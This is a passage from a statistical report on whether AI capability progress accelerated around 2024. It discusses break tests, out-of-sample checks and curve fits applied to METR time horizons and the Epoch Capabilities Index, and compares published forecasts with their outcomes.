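Tests for a break usually miss a moderate change of pace when there are only a dozen or so models. Suppose 14 models are released evenly over three years and scatter around their trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling, and the pace changes at the midpoint, on a date known in advance. The pace would have to increase by about 1.8 doublings a year for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. That is slightly less than going from one doubling every six months to one every three. Smaller changes are more likely to be missed, and searching for the date makes detection harder still. Tests will therefore often find no significant break even when the pace has changed enough to matter a great deal to a forecaster.

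Frontier scores also violate the assumption of independent errors, because a lucky record delays the next one and models with similar horizons depend on the same tasks. These effects produce flat stretches, jumps and humps in the series. Progress may also build up randomly, with each generation adding an unpredictable amount to the last. Deviations from the line then persist, and a test that assumes independent errors finds breaks too often. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, lists tests that distinguish such a series from a broken trend as one of the three major advances of the previous 15 years. Vogelsang (1997), in *Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function*, derived tests that search for the break date under both kinds of error. Doornik tests both the series and its step-to-step changes and takes the larger result. He had about 60 years of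 birth data for each country, while AI analysts have 14 uneven steps or fewer.

Daily data make the dependence much worse. If an analyst turns the 14 models into 1,000 daily values and the squared error still halves, $F$ rises from 5.0 to 498. Information criteria have the same problem. With 1,000 rows, a hinge gets a better BIC than a single line if it reduces the squared error by as little as 1.4%. Epoch AI used BIC to choose between one line and a line with a break in each version of its data, and in the daily versions that rule will almost always select the break.

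Forecasters care most about breaks near the end of the series, where searched-date tests are weakest. With 15% trimming and 14 models, the search can't place a break among the last three. In 2003, Andrews proposed a test for this case, which compares the errors of the last few observations with those of every earlier run of the same length. For the last three of 14 models there are nine earlier runs, so the p-value can only be zero or a multiple of one ninth. The test can therefore find a break at the 5% level only if the last three models miss the trend by more than every earlier run did, which would happen by chance about one time in ten. Until companies release several more models, no formal test can show whether the pace changed in the past few months.

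Finally, all the tests described so far compare a straight line with a broken one, and the true trend may be neither. If it curves smoothly upward like a quadratic, two straight segments remove about 94% of the squared error that the curvature causes in a single-line fit. The test then finds a "break" near the middle of the series, although the pace never changed abruptly. In climate research, Lund and Reeves showed that earlier tests based on two regression lines found too many changepoints. Those tests also searched for the break date, but a curved trend would add more false breaks.

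Adding a smooth curve to the comparison can change the conclusion. Suppose a quadratic leaves a squared error of 1.2 for the 14 models, the same as the hinge. It needs only three parameters, so its BIC is −26.5 and its AICc is −26.0, better than every model in the table. An analyst who had compared only one line with two would have found a break on BIC and missed the curve, which scores better without a break. The choice affects forecasts because the doubling time stays constant after a kink but keeps shrinking under a quadratic.

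### Detecting superexponential growth in simulated data

Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, tried to detect superexponential growth without assuming a break. Orban generated artificial series with exponential, S-shaped and "jolting" growth, smoothed them, estimated their derivatives and applied a detector that combined the height of peaks, the pattern of the curve and how long the pattern lasted. The detector found most of the true jolts:

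| Noise | Jolts detected | False alarms | Chance that a detection is right if one series in five has a jolt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 95% | 5% | 83% |
| Medium | 92% | 8% | 74% |
| High | 85% | 15% | 59% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Orban does not give the size of the noise at each level, so nobody can tell which row is closest to METR's data. Orban also acknowledges that the paper contains no test on real AI scores, and argues that suitable long-run data don't yet exist.

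The definition of a jolt is a more serious problem. Orban calls growth superexponential when the third derivative of capability is positive, but every growing exponential $e^{kt}$ has a positive third derivative, $k^3e^{kt}$, and so does $t^4$, whose doubling time gets longer. Orban concedes that a positive third derivative doesn't guarantee shrinking doubling times. The low false-alarm rates must therefore come from the parts of the detector that recognise the shapes Orban generated, and real progress might have a different shape.

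Taking logarithms gives a cleaner test, because the doubling time shrinks exactly when the second derivative of the logarithm is positive. But this derivative is hard to estimate from a few noisy scores. If three models come out a year apart and the logarithm of each score has an error of half a doubling, the change in yearly gain has an error of about 1.2 doublings. Growth that rises steadily from two to four doublings a year over three years increases the yearly gain by only two thirds of a doubling each year. Estimating a third derivative takes four scores, and the error grows to 2.2 doublings.

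## Checking a fitted trend against later data

Tests for a break evaluate a trend using the same scores it was fitted to. An out-of-sample check instead compares the fitted curve with data that could not have influenced the analyst's choices, usually scores from AI models released after the fit.

A curve that fits known data much better can still give a worse forecast, as METR's time horizons show. Suppose that in late February 2025 an analyst had four of the values that METR published in January 2026: 3.5 and 3.6 minutes for the two versions of GPT-4, 5 minutes for GPT-4o and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fitted to the logarithms of these values, a straight line has an R² of 0.76 and a quadratic has 0.99. For Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, the line predicts a horizon of 1.6 hours and the quadratic predicts 38 hours. METR measured 5.3 hours.

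This happens because a fit follows the noise in its own data as well as the trend. For a least-squares fit with $k$ coefficients to $n$ scores with independent errors of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\ \text{in-sample}, \qquad \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{k}{n}\right)\ \text{on new scores from the same dates.}$$

The error on new scores is 1.4 times the in-sample error with 12 models and two coefficients, and three times the in-sample error with six models and three coefficients. These ratios assume that the analyst chose the curve in advance. Trying several curves or start dates and keeping the best one widens the gap further, and nobody can calculate by how much without a list of everything the analyst would have tried.

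### Expanding-window cross-validation

An analyst doesn't have to wait for new models to run a check of this kind. Expanding-window cross-validation hides the later part of the existing data and reveals it step by step:

1. Choose the candidate curves, the smallest set of models to fit, the forecast distance and the measure of error.
2. Fit every curve to the models released up to a cutoff date.
3. Extend each curve over the forecast distance, and compare it with the models that came out in that time.
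4. Move the cutoff to the next model, refit every curve and predict again.
5. Average each curve's errors over all the cutoffs.

This example applies the procedure to a straight line and a quadratic, forecasting six months ahead. It uses the horizons of seven record-setting models from METR's January update. That list leaves out several models from 2024, so the result is only an illustration. Errors are typical misses (root mean square), measured in doublings.

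| Models in the fit | Models predicted | Straight line | Quadratic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3, GPT-5 | 1.65 | 0.76 |
| The same and o3 | GPT-5 | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| The same and GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.27 | 1.87 |
| Average | | 0.93 | 1.30 |

The straight line predicts later data better on average, although the quadratic fits the known data better at every step. The quadratic extrapolated the jump to Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a lasting acceleration, so its forecasts were too high from then on.

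An analyst has to fix the forecast distance beforehand because it can determine which curve predicts better. From the first cutoff, the quadratic does far better than the line over three months (missing by 0.23 doublings against 1.56) and still does better over six. Over twelve months, which includes Claude Opus 4.5, the line does slightly better, missing by 1.67 doublings against 1.75. An analyst who compared all three distances first could support either curve. When Epoch AI used this method to rank its eight candidate curves, it chose a six-month distance in advance. The distance should also match the purpose, since a curve that predicts the next release well may be useless for a forecast three years ahead.

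The rows of such a table look like separate tests, but they overlap. GPT-5 is in two of the three test sets, and the same four models are in every fit. If one model has a lucky score, it distorts the forecasts from every later cutoff. When $K$ errors all have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average is only as informative as

$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent errors. Twenty cutoffs with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones. A simple count gives much the same impression: the period from January 2024 to April 2026 has room for only four six-month forecasts that don't overlap, however many cutoffs an analyst uses.

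Hindsight can also affect the test through the data and the choice of candidate curves. METR published no time horizons until March 2025, and its original task suite gave 5.4 and 8.5 minutes for the two versions of GPT-4, so nobody could have made the table's first forecasts in February 2025. An analyst in 2026 who includes a curve with a bend in 2024 already knows that the data bend there. Cross-validation doesn't remove this hindsight, because it hides the later scores from the fitting procedure but not from the person who chose the curves.

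### METR's 2025 doubling times a year later

METR's own trends allow a check without this problem, because METR published them before the models that tested them. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues gave a doubling time of 212 days for the whole series and 104 days for 2024 models only. They put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, at 59 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, on 5 February 2026, so the forecasts for that date are

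$$59 \times 2^{346/212} \approx 183 \text{ minutes}, \qquad 59 \times 2^{346/104} \approx 592 \text{ minutes,}$$

or 3.0 and 9.9 hours. METR's corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes, about a fifth above the fast forecast and almost four times the slow one. The same calculation for earlier models gives a less clear picture:

| AI model | Forecast at 212 days | Forecast at 104 days | Measured |
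| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 101 min | 176 min | 138 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 142 min | 352 min | 173 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 144 min | 364 min | 289 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 183 min | 592 min | 719 min |

The first three measurements come from the original task suite, which METR also used for the 59-minute estimate. GPT-5 falls between the two forecasts. The two November models came out five days apart, and one is closer to the slow forecast and the other to the fast one. Until February 2026, the check did not favour either doubling time.

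METR measured Opus 4.6's horizon on the larger task suite it introduced in January 2026. If the change of suite raised the horizon by 11 to 55%, as it did for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the horizon on the old suite would have been between 7.7 and 10.8 hours, still much closer to the fast forecast. This conversion is rough because the old suite had few tasks long enough to measure such a model.

The measurement is also very uncertain. METR's first published figure was 14.5 hours, recorded on 20 February by akimakimov (2026) in *AGI Progress Journal*, before the correction in March. The 95% interval around 12 hours runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. That article counts 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours in the suite, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite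 as nearly saturated. Even the low end of the interval is above the slow forecast. But the lowest figure from METR's alternative treatments of the data, 5 hours 20 minutes, would exceed the slow forecast by a factor of 1.7 and fall short of the fast one by a factor of 1.9.

Checking against Opus 4.6 favours the shorter doubling time, since it was the strongest model at the time. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex the same day, and akimakimov gives its first measured horizon as 6.5 hours. That is closer to 9.9 hours than to 3.0, though the March correction could have moved it to about midway between them.

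Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes the slow forecast look more accurate, because that model lay above the long-run line. Kwa and colleagues' central date for a one-month horizon was late 2029. Working backwards from that date at 212 days per doubling puts their line at 30 to 40 minutes in February 2025 and at 1.6 to 2.1 hours when Opus 4.6 was released. The long-run trend as METR fitted it was therefore too low by a factor of about six at that release.

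Kwa and colleagues also gave an 80% interval for when AI models would reach a one-month horizon, from late 2028 to early 2031. Opus 4.6's horizon is 3.8 doublings short of one month. Even at 212 days per doubling, models would reach one month in April 2028, before the interval begins. Reaching it within the interval would require growth to slow to a doubling time of more than eight months, which Kwa and colleagues considered unlikely. They had said the interval did not account for future changes in the trend.

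This result does not show that a shorter window is better in general. A straight line fitted to six models spread over one year, with scores that scatter by half a doubling, has a standard error of about one doubling for a forecast a year past the last model. The fast forecast missed by 0.3 doublings, which is closer than anyone could have counted on. The result also depends on which version of the paper is used. The later version's 143-day doubling time for 2024 gives a forecast of 5.3 hours, less than half the measured value. OpenAI's 2018 estimate of growth in training compute also came from a recent window, and that growth stopped almost immediately afterwards.

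### Weighting several curves

A forecaster who has two plausible trends doesn't have to choose one. Averaging the slow and fast forecasts for February 2026 on the logarithmic scale gives 5.5 hours, which would have been neither the best forecast nor the worst. The weights can then change as results come in. If $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the two trends' misses for a new model, in doublings, and forecasts typically miss by $s$ doublings, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on trend B over trend A by

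$$\exp\left(\frac{m_A^2 - m_B^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

With $s = 1$ and even starting odds between the 212-day trend (A) and the faster 104-day trend (B), GPT-5 multiplies the odds on the fast trend by 1.04, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 0.62 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.57. The product is almost exactly 1, so the odds would still have been about even at the start of 2026. Opus 4.6 then multiplies them by 6.8, which raises the fast trend's weight to 87%. With the noise-adjusted horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, the weight rises only to 69%, and with the lowest estimate it falls slightly below half. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the Opus 4.6 measurement, and the choice of estimate for it affects the result more than the three earlier models together.

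These weights only compare the listed trends, so one of them still ends up with most of the weight even if the true trend is missing. The weights are also only reliable if the forecast's error range is realistic. A forecaster who sets $s$ at half a doubling will be nearly certain of the fast trend after Opus 4.6.

### Reporting every defensible fit

Psychologists developed a more direct remedy for researcher degrees of freedom, which is to run every reasonable analysis and publish all the results. Sara Steegen, Francis Tuerlinckx, Andrew Gelman and Wolf Vanpaemel called this a multiverse analysis in 2016. They reanalyzed a published study that linked women's menstrual cycles to their religious and political views, using different ways of classifying and excluding its participants. This gave more than a hundred versions of the data, and whether the result was statistically significant depended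 heavily on the version.

Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson proposed the specification curve. An analyst lists every combination of choices that is sensible and not redundant, runs them all, and plots the estimates from smallest to largest. A panel under the plot marks the choices behind each estimate, so a reader can see which ones affect the result most. The last step tests all the estimates together by comparing the curve with curves from shuffled data that contain no effect. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson ran 1,728 versions of an analysis behind the claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people, and very few gave a significant effect.

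An analyst fitting a trend to METR's time horizons can choose among three start dates, Epoch AI's four ways of preparing the data, two scales for measuring errors and five curve shapes, which makes 120 possible fits before allowing for a break. To test the whole set, the analyst could simulate many series with a constant doubling time and the same noise as the real data, run all 120 fits on each series, and count how many fits show an acceleration. If 90 of the 120 fits to the real data show an acceleration, and the simulated series rarely show one in more than 40, the acceleration doesn't depend on a lucky choice of fit.

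A small part of such a grid can be filled in from published forecasts. The entries give the date at which AI models would reach a one-month 50% horizon:

| Fit begins in | Exponential | Bends upward | S-shaped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | late 2029 (Kwa and colleagues) | – | never (Ge and colleagues) |
| 2023 | September 2028 (Moss) | November 2027 or January 2028 (Moss) | almost never (Moss) |
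| 2024 | 2027 to early 2028 (Kwa and colleagues) | – | – |

A dash marks a combination that none of the three analyses covers. Moss's two upward-bending dates come from a quadratic and a power law, and the entry for Ge and colleagues is "never" because their curve has a ceiling of under four hours. In the exponential column, changing the start date moves the forecast by about two years. In the 2023 row, an upward bend brings the forecast forward by eight to ten months, and an S-curve changes it to "never". The grid isn't a proper multiverse, because the three analyses used different models, task suites and methods. The empty cells would matter most to someone who believes that growth has been accelerating since 2024.

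*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is the closest thing to a multiverse analysis of METR's trend, but it varies only how METR turns human attempts into task lengths. METR treats each length as exact, although some are estimated from a few attempts and others are guesses. Allowing for that uncertainty widened the intervals for individual horizons by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler notes that it could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but testing this would require data that METR hasn't published. The doubling time therefore seems robust to errors in task length, but the analysis doesn't test different start dates or curves, which change it by far more than 10%.

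The share of fits in a full grid that agree with a claim isn't the probability that the claim is true, since an analyst can raise that share by adding ten more variants of one curve. Bad choices also count as much as good ones unless somebody removes them. For example, a mechanically generated grid would include a fit that measures errors in squared minutes, despite its flaws.

### Forecasts that have resolved

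Registering a forecast before the next release avoids most of these problems, because the analyst can't adjust it afterwards. A useful registration states the start date, curve and forecast distance, gives a range as well as a central value, and names the task suite that will decide the outcome. The last item matters in practice, since METR has changed its tasks twice in 2026, most recently in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Few published forecasts of time horizons meet this standard, but several had dates and numbers:

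| Forecast | Made in | Prediction | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph on the AI 2027 website | April 2025 | 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025 | 30 to 60 minutes |
| AI 2027, coding benchmark | April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025 | about 75% that month |
| A METR researcher | January 2026 | 50% horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | about 12 hours by February |
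| Superforecasters | May 2026 | 80% horizon of 3 to 4 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in late May |

The first two rows come from an August 2025 discussion of GPT-5's results under tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, up from 20 for the previous best. One commenter called this strong evidence against the superexponential curve and doubted that any model would reach eight times that length by the end of the year, and none did. This is weaker evidence against the simulations behind the forecast than against the published graph, because the graph's curve predicted longer horizons than the simulations did.

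The superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, instead underestimated progress. According to gentic.news (2026), Claude Mythos reached their year-end range within about three weeks of the forecast. That account is second-hand and relies on a social media post, but its figure of 30 to 60 minutes for the best systems of 2025 is consistent with GPT-5's 25 minutes in August. Mythos also reached the level on the AI 2027 graph, about five months later than the graph predicted.

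*I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits a METR researcher's own January forecast of time horizons, which had a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. The researcher had set the median somewhat above the long-run trend because recent growth might be faster. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had covered half the distance to that median. The researcher then guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them. By autumn, according to a report relayed by Faisal, GPT-6 Astra was finishing tasks of about a working week, which matches the 80th percentile of the January forecast and is well below the revised guess. The original forecast was too low, though not wildly, and the correction may turn out to be too large.

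Greenblatt (2025) had made the opposite adjustment half a year earlier in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had seen fairly good arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, which would have required a doubling about every two months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. He estimated doubling times of about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Kwa and colleagues got 104 days from 2024 models, so a doubling time for a single year depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. Less than six months after Greenblatt's post, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours. Both he and the METR researcher were reacting to one new model, so their adjustments have the same weakness as a fit with a late start date.

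Others expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies had used up the easy gains from reinforcement learning. So far, the evidence from one company, Anthropic, is against this. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that METR's investigation found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. If METR chose October 2025 because the trend in scores bent there, the interval is too narrow, as in any test at a date found by searching.

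Whether a forecast came true can also depend on the kind of work used to check it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's data on tasks inside the company. At 80% success, the horizon on those tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. Real work is a harder test than an automatically scored benchmark, but its difficulty also changes, because staff tend to hand over harder jobs as the models improve, which holds down the measured success rate. METR's November tests are consistent with Naam's result on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, while the exponential trend continued on tasks that a computer can check.

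## Whether AI progress sped up in 2024

In METR's 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues could not tell whether the faster growth of time horizons in 2024 and early 2025 was real or noise. They wrote that if growth stayed faster than before, later work should use changepoint analysis to test whether the difference in slope was statistically significant.

Growth kept exceeding its earlier pace, and several analysts have since fitted breaks to METR's time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index or both. Nearly all found that progress sped up, usually in the first half of 2024. They estimate speed-ups ranging from 40% to almost eightfold and disagree about the cause.

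### A hinge in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI searched for a break in the ECI using data up to December 2025. The standard index leaves out models from before 2023 and models with fewer than four benchmark scores. Epoch relaxed both rules to extend the data further back, which gave it 149 models starting from December 2021. Of these, 17 set a record at release. Epoch fitted two connected lines to those 17 models, tried 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet, and kept the date with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024.

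The index rose 8.3 points a year before the hinge and 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast. Epoch resampled the data many times and refitted the lines, which gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two slopes and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the hinge.

The two-line fit had an AIC 5.2 points lower and a BIC 3.4 points lower than a single line. In 2,000 resampled datasets, it had the lower AIC 90% of the time and the lower BIC about 80% of the time. Resampling shows that the result doesn't depend on one or two AI models, but not how often a search over 5,000 dates would find an equally good hinge if the true trend were straight. If the hinge date had been fixed in advance, the p-value would be about 0.7%, and correcting for the search would make it several times larger.

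Epoch calculated a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of the hinge, which raises a 20% prior probability of a break to 59% and a 50% prior to 85%.

Epoch compared the hinge only with a straight line and left smooth acceleration for later work. Fitting a quadratic to the same 17 records gives a result between those of the line and the hinge. The last column extends each curve to 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the next model in Epoch's later data to hold the record for more than two months.

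| Curve | Squared error | BIC | AICc | Forecast for June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One line | 237 | 50.4 | 49.7 | 156.9 |
| Quadratic | 180 | 48.6 | 47.9 | 163.4 |
| Hinge in April 2024 | 138 | 47.0 | 46.9 | 162.9 |

Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The hinge and the quadratic both predicted this to within a point, while the straight line was 5.6 points too low, or about half a year of progress at the line's slope. None of the three curves was fitted to data from 2026, so this is better evidence of a speed-up than the information criteria. It doesn't show whether progress changed pace on some date or accelerated gradually, and the hinge and the quadratic will still be only about two points apart at the end of 2026.

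### The quiet year before the hinge

The rate of 8.3 points a year before April 2024 is an average over two very different periods. The table gives the rate between the first and last records of each period in Epoch's data.

| Stretch | First and last model | Points per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2021 to March 2023 | Gopher to GPT-4 | 17 |
| March 2023 to April 2024 | GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo | 1.4 |
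| April 2024 to November 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro | 17 |

If the early scores are accurate, progress before GPT-4 was as fast as it has been since the 2024 break, which ended a 13-month lull. But that early rate is very uncertain. The 90% interval for the score of Gopher, a DeepMind language model, runs from 82 to 110 points. Starting from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 instead gives about 7 points a year up to GPT-4. Because of this uncertainty, Epoch AI warned readers to treat scores from before 2023 with caution.

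Epoch also says that its conclusions don't change substantially without the early models. The fit still shows a speed-up without them, but its size changes a lot. When the fit begins with GPT-4 and the hinge stays in April 2024, the slope rises from 2.7 points a year before the hinge to 16.2 after it, a sixfold increase rather than the near-doubling found with the early models. The slope after the hinge hardly changes, because all the models that determine it are still in the data. The ratio between the two slopes depends mostly on how much of the period before GPT-4 the analyst includes.

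METR's horizons also grew fast before and after the lull. On the original task suite, the horizon doubled about every 115 days from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and every 112 days from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5. The first rate is much less reliable because METR tested a substitute for GPT-3.5.

### The date of the hinge in METR's series

Epoch AI estimated that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% at a hinge in October 2024. Refitting the horizons in Epoch's table with a hinge on that date gives doubling times of about 200 days before it and 140 days after.

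Other analyses of the same series put the hinge about half a year earlier. One independent analyst fitted two connected lines to the logarithms of the horizons of METR's record-setting models, and they had a lower BIC than a single line. The analyst then removed a random 20% of the models, refitted both versions and repeated this several thousand times. The two lines still came out ahead. A reader with long experience of this kind of regression warned that the location of a hinge is rarely robust, so the analyst also collected the dates:

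| Percentile | Hinge date |
| --- | --- |
| 5th | January 2023 |
| 25th | late February 2024 |
| 50th | late April 2024 |
| 75th | early May 2024 |
| 95th | mid-May 2024 |

Half of the hinge dates fall within a window of about 11 weeks, so the hinge is less erratic than expected. But in at least one run in twenty it falls at the beginning of 2023 or earlier. The upper end of the range is close to the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the last weak model to set a record before horizons began to rise quickly.

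In a second independent comparison, from 2026, AIC ranked a two-segment trend first, a quadratic second and a straight line third. The two segments met in March 2024 for 50% horizons and in April 2024 for 80% horizons. With 14 AI models in the data, the small-sample correction to AIC would penalize the two-segment trend about two points more than the quadratic, which could reverse a narrow win. Korenblit also found a bend in early 2024, but only slightly preferred a two-segment trend to a straight one.

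Epoch's later date seems to come largely from how it dated the models. Its table uses the release date of the exact version that METR tested, so GPT-4o appears in November 2024 instead of May. By then Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon three times as long, so GPT-4o doesn't set a record and most of the lull disappears from the frontier series. With Epoch's dates, a hinge in October 2024 leaves 13% less squared error than one in May 2024. With the original release dates of GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, a hinge in May leaves 16% less than one in October. Both ways of dating the models are defensible, but the choice moves the apparent break from before the first reasoning models to just after them.

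### Eight curves on four metrics

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a broader analysis, which judged curves by how well they predicted later models instead of how well they fitted known ones. It used four metrics, and the table shows the earliest date from which Epoch made forecasts for each:

| Metric | What it combines | First cutoff | Sped up? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECI | Many benchmarks, from GPT-3.5 on | June 2024 | yes |
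| METR's 50% time horizon | Software tasks timed on people, on a logarithmic scale | January 2024 | yes |
| Mathematics index | MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and MathArena | September 2024 | yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Programming tasks with five attempts and no outside tools | January 2025 | no |

Epoch built the last two indices itself, using a model of question difficulty similar to the one behind the ECI. It fitted eight curves to each metric. Two were a single straight line and a line that could break once. Five could only curve upward: a logarithmic speed-up, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. The eighth, which Epoch called the reasoning split, had one line for reasoning models and another for all other models. The analysis was designed to detect acceleration, and a smooth slowdown would have shown up only as a win for one of the straight-line options.

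On average across the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, the reasoning split gave the best predictions over six months. It had a jump in level when reasoning models arrived, and its slope for those models was two to three times as steep as for other models. All three metrics gave strong evidence that progress was faster than a single line fitted to data since 2023 would imply.

The ranking of the other curves was much less clear. To find near-ties, Epoch repeated the comparison with single models or blocks of days left out. A curve joined the "best-performing" set if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these repetitions. The release-based versions had 15 records and therefore only 15 repetitions, so a single win (6.7%) was enough to include a curve. Epoch calls the method approximate and doesn't present it as a formal test.

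Several upward-bending curves did well on each metric, so Epoch concluded that it "cannot pin down a precise growth rate". The choice of curve matters most for long forecasts, because the reasoning split settles into a constant pace while a quadratic or a hyperbola keeps accelerating. Six-month forecasts can't distinguish these curves well, and there has been time for only a few such forecasts since the first reasoning models came out.

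WeirdML V2 was the exception, since a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch suggested that companies had not trained models for such a restricted setting, where a model can't run tools or keep trying until something works. But the index has only about a year of noisy scores from before reasoning models, so a fitted trend could easily miss a break in late 2024. The result is weak evidence that progress on such tasks stayed steady, although it counts against the idea that every benchmark shows the same acceleration.

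### Reasoning models or an earlier change

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Most of the estimated hinges are earlier. Epoch's interval for the ECI ends on 19 August 2024, and 95% of the hinge dates in the resampled METR series are no later than mid-May. This looks like strong evidence against the idea that reasoning models caused the speed-up.

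A connected pair of lines is biased towards an early date, however, if the real change included a jump. Such lines can't jump, so the steep segment has to start early in order to reach the higher level in time. Suppose the old trend has slope $a$, and the new one starts $J$ points higher and has slope $b$. If there are enough models on both sides, the best hinge will be close to the point where the two lines cross, which comes before the jump by

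$$\frac{J}{b-a}.$$

Epoch AI later refitted the reasoning and non-reasoning lines with data from September 2026. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line. The reasoning line rises 14.2 points a year and the non-reasoning line 6.4, so they cross 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. An analyst fitting a hinge would therefore place it in about early 2024 even if nothing had changed until September 2024.

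Scores of the non-reasoning models are a better test, because they can't include any effect of reasoning. Epoch's straight line for them rises by 6 points a year, but it doesn't fit them well. GPT-4 is 3 points above the line, Claude 3 Opus is almost 3 points below it, and GPT-4.5 is 2 points above it. The scores barely moved at first and then climbed steadily:

| Non-reasoning records | Period | Points per year |
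| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus | March 2023 to February 2024 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 | February 2024 to February 2025 | 10.8 |
| All ten records | March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 |

The second and third rows are regressions on all the records in the period. From early 2024, non-reasoning models improved at about three quarters of the pace of the later reasoning models. By this measure, most of the increase in slope came before or alongside reasoning models, and reasoning added a jump and a smaller increase in slope.

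GPT-4 accounts for the whole difference between 6.4 and 10.8 points a year. The interval for its score runs from 121 to 130 points. If its true score were 121, non-reasoning models would have gained nearly 6 points in the first of the two periods, and the rate of progress would have roughly doubled in early 2024. The size of the change is therefore uncertain, but the steady climb during 2024 doesn't depend on GPT-4.

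METR's measurements also show no jump with the first reasoning models. On the original task suite, o1-preview had a horizon of 22 minutes. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released a month later, which is not a reasoning model, reached 30 minutes. Reasoning models took a clear lead only in December 2024, when o1 reached 39 minutes.

Many people now attribute the speed-up to reinforcement learning, which companies can use with or without long written reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at software engineering when it came out in June 2024, and some observers suspected that Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Kwa and colleagues read failed attempts by AI models and found that, at about the same time, models from GPT-4o onward had become better at recovering from mistakes. In a sample of 31 failures by the November 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 consisted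 of repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. The samples are small, and o1's failures were on harder tasks, but training on long sequences of actions should produce this kind of improvement.

An earlier form of reinforcement learning, based on human ratings of models' answers, can't explain a break in 2024, because OpenAI had already used it for InstructGPT, released in January 2022. Better training data might explain one, but nobody outside the companies can date the improvements.

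The independent analyst who resampled METR's series first dated the start of the faster trend to February or March 2024, and noted that several non-reasoning models were already on it. The analyst later fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, including models that had set no record. The analyst called the result good evidence that reasoning was responsible for the faster trend, but said companies might have scaled up reinforcement learning at the same time.

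Epoch AI similarly concedes that the split is an imperfect label for several changes within a few months: more computing power when models answer questions, more reinforcement learning after the initial training, and written reasoning. The split can't separate the effects of these changes, partly because the two types of model hardly overlap in time. In Epoch's September data, every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) counts as a reasoning model. Only two reasoning records, o1-mini and o1, fall in the same months as non-reasoning records. After that, a line for reasoning models is a line for recent models, and any other improvement made in 2025 would raise it too.

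The overlap does support a jump in the ECI. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 and the best new non-reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2. This 7.5-point gap is more than a year of progress at the non-reasoning pace. Reasoning probably caused the gap, but reinforcement learning and better training for tool use are more plausible causes of the faster growth that began earlier in the year.

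### Whether three metrics count as three confirmations

The ECI, METR's horizons and a mathematics index share several sources of error, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if those sources were separate.

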